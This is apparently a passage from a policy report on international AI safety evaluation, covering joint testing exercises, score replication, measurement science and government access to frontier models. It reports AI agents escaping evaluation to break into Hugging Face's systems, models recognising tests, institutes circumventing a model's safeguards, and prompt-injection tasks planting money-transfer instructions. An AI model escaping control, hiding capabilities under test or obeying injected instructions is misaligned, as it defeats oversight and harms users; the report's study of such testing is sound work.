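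How much to withhold depends on the audience. The public might learn only how an evaluator built and checked a dangerous set of questions, while a developer might receive the full details of a weakness in order to fix it. The institute suggests that trusted bodies, such as members of the Network, could also receive sensitive material under suitable controls.

These rules are reasonable on security grounds, but they would let only members of the Network inspect the evidence for an alarming result. Other governments would have to rely on a summary, which would matter most if the result concerned a Chinese model or if Western governments wanted China to act on it. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with intelligence about suspected weapons programmes, but the accused state belongs to the agency and can reply to its Board.

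### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned a regular review of the science. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February of that year. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the team of more than 30 people who wrote it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, provided the secretariat.

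Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate.

Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or the governments that supported it. The writers therefore don't have to negotiate with diplomats, and they can publish far more often than the IPCC. A government can also nominate an adviser, praise the report at a summit and later reject any sentence in it without contradicting itself.

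China nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition but the United States did not, the reverse of their positions on the Network. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio said the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. The content did not depend on American support, but the report is weaker as a shared reference without the backing of the government that oversees most of the leading developers.

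The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no policy recommendations and presents no tests of its own. It reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker result than finding that the models could provide such help. The report also warns that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

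Some of the report is already out of date. In February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two descriptions use different measures, but anyone relying on the first would badly underestimate current models.

### The UN's scientific panel

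The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The idea came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General had created in 2023, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the panel's terms, according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

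The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes a report each year and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, covering only non-military AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, without prescribing policy. The UN does not review or approve the findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline if they lose the balance between them.

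The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, four months after the Panel's first meeting. It covered seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In a United Nations release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the report as "independently verified", which is a rather strong claim given that the Panel does no testing itself.

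Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week. The United States took part at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Panel's next annual report is due for a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

The Panel's first brief drew a conclusion about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), released on 21 September, summarises the brief. The Panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that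 goal, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the brief treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model and neglected OpenAI's responsibility for overseeing it. They also criticised the choice of case and the Panel's lack of openness. In its announcement, the Panel acknowledges that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity and calls this the "default interpretation", but it describes the agents' goals as the more serious concern. Both explanations could be true, since a company can train a model badly and also fail to contain it.

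The Panel produced the brief in months, which the IPCC could not have done under its normal procedure. It published an unedited version so that leaders could see it during the General Assembly. The Panel could work this quickly because no government had to agree to the brief, so the brief binds none of them. Bengio leads both this Panel and the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two is less persuasive than agreement between entirely separate groups.

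### Joint findings on named models

The Network's first exercise named a model, but the three subjects it tested have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The Network's consensus areas and best practice document cover methods and contain no findings about any model. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report can draw conclusions about particular systems, but those conclusions come from independent experts.

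The American and British institutes came closer to a joint conclusion in 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports that November and December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institutes ran separate sets of tests and combined the results. This let them test more, but one institute had not necessarily confirmed the other's figures.

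In the American cyber tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 public challenges, compared with 14 for the best of the other models. The four-challenge difference is suggestive but could be chance. Both institutes usually got past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is probably the clearest conclusion the two governments published together about a named model.

These were joint technical findings on named models in areas that governments worry about. The institutes compared each model with others but did not set a score that would count as dangerous, so they did not decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 had a dangerous capability. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

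The two institutes kept working with the same companies after the Trump administration renamed the American one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how both institutes had looked for weaknesses in their safeguards, and how the companies had then worked to fix them. The testing helped the companies, but other governments learned about it mainly from the companies themselves.

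## Can different institutes get the same result from the same AI model?

When the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, neither had to reproduce the other's figures. But a government that relies on a foreign institute's score needs to know whether its own testers would get a similar score. The Network ran three joint exercises relevant to this question, in November 2024, early 2025 and July 2025. In the first, three institutes gave the same model the same reading test, and the highest and lowest scores were more than 9 points apart.

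### Three scores for one model

The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The testers chose public tests that strong models had nearly mastered. The table gives their results on two of them, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
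|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the maths problems, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text. If a model reaches the limit before answering, or answers in a form the code does not recognise, the software marks it wrong however good its reasoning was. After the testers fixed these problems, Singapore's score almost matched the American one.

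On the reading test, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American testers let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean testers gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. None of the three scores is wrong, but a government that received only the British score would have judged the model less capable than one that received only the American score.

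### Ten languages

The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The participating members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to make the models reveal private information, infringe copyright, help with crimes or ignore their instructions. The report names both models but does not say which model produced which results.

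Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English.

A third AI model also graded the responses. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The disagreements most often arose when a response opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model recommended consulting a professional but also explained what the test would need.

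Some questions meant different things in different countries. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright there since 2016, so a prompt about infringing that copyright no longer tested anything.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, which kept the settings consistent but meant that the main results came from one institute. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests using slightly different hardware or software to run the models. This was the closest the exercise came to a replication, but the report's main findings don't include a figure for how closely their scores matched Singapore's.

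Before the main test, the testers did three runs in English and two in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run per language. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) describes how ISO distinguishes repeatability, which concerns variation within one laboratory, from precision between laboratories. The extra runs were evidence of repeatability, not that different laboratories would agree.

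The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French test of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. The members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results. Again, though, only one institute ran the tests.

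### Agents, fraud and private information

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents and was the Network's largest so far. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that test results and model capabilities were not the primary focus, and it identifies the models only by letters. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests on the same models, and governments can't use the scores to judge a particular product.

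Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages. The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained an instruction to do harm, such as sending the user's money to a stranger.
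- The request was harmless but vague or risky. For instance, the user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

Human annotators passed an agent if it handled the task safely, and two other models graded the same work for comparison. The averages for the AI graders come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

| Model | Measure | Average | Range across languages |
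|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (larger, closed) | Tasks passed | 46% | 33–57% |
| Agent B (smaller, open) | Tasks passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| Grader C (large, closed) | Disagreement with human annotators | 23% | 15–36% |
| Grader D (smaller, open) | Disagreement with human annotators | 28% | 23–41% |

The pass rates, which look alarming, reflect both safety and competence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get the tools to work, and in English such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. But an agent could pass because it wasn't capable enough to follow a malicious instruction. The Canadian team thought this explained some of the better results in Farsi, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

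The AI graders made some plain mistakes. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, both graders classed the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. People also disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

The Canadian team's chapter gives Agent A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French team's chapter gives 60%. The figures may differ because the teams treated unclassifiable tasks differently.

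### Agents and cyberattacks

In the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. In each challenge, the agent must find a hidden string of text. The agents normally had ten attempts per challenge, up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

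| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two versions that asked for more reasoning, one with a worked example | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty in the score shrank over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
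| Temperature (randomness of the output) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | On Intercode, Model E's score fell by about two-fifths, while Model F's changed little |
| Tools | Removed either the Python or the command tools | Scores fell slightly, with Model E struggling most without the command tools |

On Cybench, both models solved only about one challenge in ten. When the testers fitted a statistical model to all the variations together, the choice of benchmark mattered most, and neither the prompts nor the tools had a significant effect. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from tests of two models far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The testers warned that a token limit could matter more for capable models.

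The report is inconsistent about which model did worse at high temperatures. Its detailed results show that Model E did, but its summary attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's web page repeats this. The summary is probably a mistake, since several separate analyses in the report point to Model E. An institute that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

The three institutes agreed on a common setup and then divided the variations among themselves, so the published analysis pools their work rather than comparing the institutes. Only the first of the three exercises showed different institutes' scores for the same test side by side in its main results.

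### Where the differences come from

Much of the disagreement between testers comes from elicitation, as in the reading test. Such disagreement is a mistake only if the testers meant to measure the same thing. In the first exercise, the institutes found it useful to report the range of scores across prompting strategies, which gives readers more information than the score from one institute's preferred strategy.

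An agent's results also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and information and controls when it stops. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many setups and found that the information an agent had about its task affected its score more than the choice of model or the budget. Chance also had a large effect. In 42% of the setups, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others.

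The tools a model has can affect how many tokens it needs. When testers in the third exercise removed Model F's Python tool, it still ran Python through the command tools, but its token use on Intercode rose 120-fold. A tester with a tight token limit might have recorded some of the model's successes as failures.

However, a model that reaches its token limit does not necessarily need a larger one. Model E used up its tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly repeated itself, and doubling the limit hardly helped. Model F tended to give up early. Testers have to raise the limit to find out whether it matters.

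Institutes that use different AI graders can give identical answers different scores. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two AI graders mark the same 989 research reports. One scored them 8.0 points lower on average, but the two ranked the agents that produced them in nearly the same order. Two institutes might therefore agree on which model is more capable and still disagree on whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

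A consistent AI grader may still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI grader that judged the same episode twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But AI graders were biased, and the direction of their errors depended on which model did the grading and what information its prompt included.

Test questions that leak into a model's training data can also distort results. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of 100 problems unaided, but has seen 30 of them, with answers, in training. It gets those 30 right and half of the remaining 70, for a score of 65. An institute with a fresh set of equally hard problems would get about 50. If both institutes use the leaked set, they will agree on 65, but both will overestimate the model's ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, therefore covers whether testers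 checked for leaked questions and what they found.

Bugs in a test can also lower every institute's score. One Intercode challenge told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Not every fault caused the failure, since the agents could often have solved the challenge another way, but the scores may be too low. Two institutes using the same faulty copy of a test would not discover the fault by comparing total scores.

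Finally, a company can withdraw a model it hosts, or update it without changing the name that testers use to reach it. *AgentStripes* (2026) warns that it may then be impossible to reproduce the model's behaviour, and recommends storing both a score and the evidence behind it. Tools and websites change too, so *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording software versions and everything the agent did. Institutes can avoid part of the problem by each keeping a copy of an open model, but many of the most capable models are closed.

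Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Seah and colleagues found several cases in which an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated.

### How measurement laboratories check one another

National measurement institutes face a similar problem with kilograms and volts, because a manufacturer in one country may need customers in another to trust its calibration certificates. In 1999, institutes from 38 countries signed the CIPM MRA, an arrangement to recognise one another's standards and certificates, named after the international committee that drew it up. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*.

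The institutes don't simply take one another's word. They regularly measure the same thing and compare results. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, describe the usual procedure:

1. One institute, the pilot, writes a protocol, which an expert committee must approve.
2. The pilot chooses a "travelling standard", such as a weight or a force sensor, and checks that it is stable enough to survive the journey.
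3. Each institute measures the standard and reports its result with an uncertainty budget, an itemised estimate of everything that could have thrown the measurement off.
4. The pilot measures the standard again during the circulation, in case it has drifted.
5. The pilot calculates a reference value from the valid results and works out how far each institute was from it.
6. All the participants review the report, and the committee approves it for publication.

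The rules also make it hard to hide a poor result. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), from BIPM, the international bureau that maintains the results, requires registration before measurements begin and generally forbids institutes to withdraw. The published report gives each participant's name and results.

The IAEA can test its laboratories with samples whose composition it already knows, but national institutes are often the best in the world at what they measure, so nobody has a more accurate result to check theirs against. The pilot institute therefore calculates the reference value from the participants' own results. Where a reference value would not make sense, BIPM rules allow each pair of institutes to be compared instead. AI testers are in much the same position as the national institutes, since nobody has a frontier model whose abilities are known in advance.

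Participants may use different methods, because the aim is to compare what each can do. In 2019, institutes compared their kilograms using several techniques, such as weighing an object against an electromagnetic force and measuring silicon crystals. The reference value was 0.0188 milligrams below the mass unit that BIPM maintained. When the institutes repeated the comparison in 2021, the difference was 0.0152 milligrams. The change is less than half the standard uncertainty of either value.

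Agreement between different methods is strong evidence, because they are unlikely to share the same flaw. In 2025 the Network instead standardised prompts and software, which made results easier to compare. But an exercise with a common setup can't show whether institutes would agree if each tested a model in its own way. Ideally, institutes would run both kinds of test.

BIPM has a separate category, the pilot study, for new fields and for training. It does not normally accept a pilot study as sufficient evidence of what a laboratory can measure. The Network's exercises are most like pilot studies, and the first was explicitly a pilot.

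Full comparisons take a lot of time and resources. When the programme had grown to almost 1,400 comparisons, COOMET (2016), a regional group of measurement institutes, noted that it took significant resources. Organisers generally plan to have results within three years, and a company might withdraw an AI model long before then. But AI institutes could work much faster, since they can all test a copy of an open model on the same day, whereas a physical weight has to travel from one laboratory to the next.

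### A score for disagreement

Calibration laboratories often compare two results with an E score, which ISO (2022) includes in its standard on the statistics of laboratory comparisons. In 2026, for example, the Spanish institute INTA is using it to score laboratories that take turns measuring the same temperature calibrator, worth about €10,000. For two results, the formula is:

E = (a − b) / √(Ua² + Ub²)

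Here a and b are the two results, and Ua and Ub are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually about twice the standard error, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If E is above 1 or below −1, the results differ by more than their uncertainties are likely to explain.

Suppose one AI institute finds that a model solves 62 of 100 tasks, and another finds that it solves 45 of 100 similar tasks. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.9 points for the first institute and 5.0 for the second. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of 9.7 and 9.9. Then:

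E = (62 − 45) / √(9.7² + 9.9²) = 17 / 13.9 ≈ 1.22

The institutes disagree. Chance in task selection would produce a gap this large only about 1.4% of the time, so the institutes should look for another explanation, such as different prompts or a bug. The score does not show which institute is right.

The same calculation works on the November 2024 results. The ± figures appear to be standard errors, because they match the standard errors expected from the number of questions in each test. If Singapore's maths score had a similar uncertainty, E was more than 3 between its first result and the American one. After the testers fixed the code, E fell to about 0.1. For the British and American maths scores, E was about 1.0, which is borderline.

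For the reading test, the British and American scores give an E of 9.4. The institutes knew why their scores differed, but their ± figures reflected only the limited number of questions, not the choice of prompt. Measurement scientists call variation that the stated uncertainties miss "dark uncertainty". *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) points out that dark uncertainty matters more as laboratories reduce the errors they do know about. An AI institute that adds thousands of questions will get a very small margin of error, but its score will depend on the prompt as much as before.

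An E below 1 can also be misleading, because large uncertainties make disagreement hard to detect. On a test with 40 tasks, such as Cybench, two institutes with scores near 50% would have to differ by about 22 points before E exceeded 1, so scores of 40% and 60% would count as consistent.

The formula assumes that the two results are independent. If both institutes used the same 100 tasks, they should make a paired comparison, task by task, because an unusually easy or hard set would affect both results. Suppose the model solved 40 of the tasks in both institutes' runs and failed 33 in both. It solved another 22 only in the first institute's run and 5 only in the second's. The totals are still 62 and 45, but only the 27 tasks with different outcomes help explain the gap. If each of these were equally likely to favour either institute, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur only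 about 0.15% of the time. The paired comparison therefore gives much stronger evidence of a real difference than the E score did.

It also identifies the 27 transcripts that testers should read first. Some of the differences will be due to chance, since the same model had mixed results over ten attempts on about half of the Intercode challenges. Each institute should therefore run every task several times and compare the success rates for each task.

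## Who gives AI testers access, and who must accept what they find?

Two institutes can compare their results task by task only if both can run the model. Anyone can download an open model, but developers keep most of the strongest models on their own servers. An institute can test one of these before release only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to give access. In Britain and the United States, access depends on the developer's agreement. EU officials can legally demand access, though mainly to models that companies already offer in Europe.

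### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). In April 2026, for example, the institute published the results of its tests on a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

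The US government also tests models by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These 2024 agreements are memorandums of understanding, which set out how the parties intend to work together and usually can't be enforced in court.

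In June the government used a stronger tool, a Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to revoke access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions cut off foreign users, and the government lifted the Fable 5 restrictions in July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

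OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models early, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). It may have been legally voluntary, but a developer that had just seen the government cut off a competitor's foreign customers had a strong reason to agree.

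### The US testing framework

President Trump had ordered a more regular procedure on 2 June. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to create two things. One was a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

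- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Nobody can use it to keep a model off the market, as the FDA can with a drug, although Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". A draft from May would have allowed 90 days of access.

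The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The review applies only to closed models, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). That would leave out the open models that Meta, Nvidia and many Chinese companies develop.

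The public can therefore read the order but not the framework, and the tests would stay classified even if the White House published the framework. The secrecy is partly justified, for the reasons the Canadian institute gave for withholding some test questions. But a foreign government that learns an American model is "covered" can't tell what the model did to get that label.

The order also gives security agencies the main role and NIST, which houses the American AI institute, only a consulting role. The Americans who compare testing methods with other institutes may therefore not hold the most important results. The order allows confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to cover the government's access, which could stop officials from sharing their findings even with a close ally.

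### The EU's powers

Of these regimes, only the EU AI Act lets officials demand a frontier model and test it themselves. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Models qualify mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, but the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that there could be little doubt Mythos would qualify.

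Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

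If a developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through the developer's servers or to the source code. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers are considerable, but they cover only models that a company places on the European market. The Commission can do little about a model while its developer offers it only to American customers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has no such powers over AI developers and had to negotiate for months before it could begin testing Mythos 5 in September 2026. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

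### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating large frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | Publication and reporting | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No annual audit, but developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played |
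| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of the three appears to give government testers a right of access to unreleased models. They mostly require developers to describe their own precautions and report when something has gone wrong. Illinois goes furthest because it will also require someone outside the company to check the company's work.

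The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which CMS called "hardly a major disincentive". New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, and its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. The state laws also may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

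### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners.

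The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that officials privately feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, attributes Politico's report to a senior administration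 official and a person familiar with the matter. The official said that the aim was to secure American systems first, that the companies were American, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, with the September releases, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed that it had withheld the models it released on 22 September.

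On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The evidence is weaker for the later events. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". The evidence for the American request comes from unnamed officials, but they include at least one from each government, since a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report. The reversal would remove an obstacle but would not require any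 company to share anything.

The officials said the request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently exclude Britain. The August framework supports this account, because it gives American agencies up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. But if a company releases a model to the public as soon as the American agencies finish, the British institute can test it and warn of any problems only after release.

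Commentators disagreed about how much Britain had lost. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety in general, because he thought the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses when the British institute can't test American models.

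When Iran shuts out nuclear inspectors, the IAEA can at least report that Iran has breached its safeguards agreement, but an AI developer that refuses access to the British institute breaches no such agreement.

### Three commitments on evaluation

Governments made three new commitments that autumn. The first, published on 21 September, was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or ministers from twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

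The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, Japan or South Korea. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that France was also missing. Half of the Network's ten members were absent, although other leaders can still add their names.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with qualified evaluators "granted sufficient access to assess risks", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They also want governments to coordinate standards and ensure that countries in every region can obtain "trusted evaluation". They are mostly asking others to act, and did not themselves commit to testing any model together or sharing results. They ask UN members only to "explore" the proposed international institution.

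Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. They promised regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. Where appropriate, they will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

The two governments were more cautious about joint testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them only to "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". They did not promise to run a coordinated evaluation, let alone to accept each other's findings. The partnership could still matter, because two institutes with secure channels and exchanged staff can learn a good deal about each other's competence. American and European drug regulators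 went through something similar before they began relying on each other's factory inspections.

The third text was the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France negotiated with companies as well as governments. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) both appeared on 9 November, the day of the meeting. The signatories, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), were:

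- Nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- Nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

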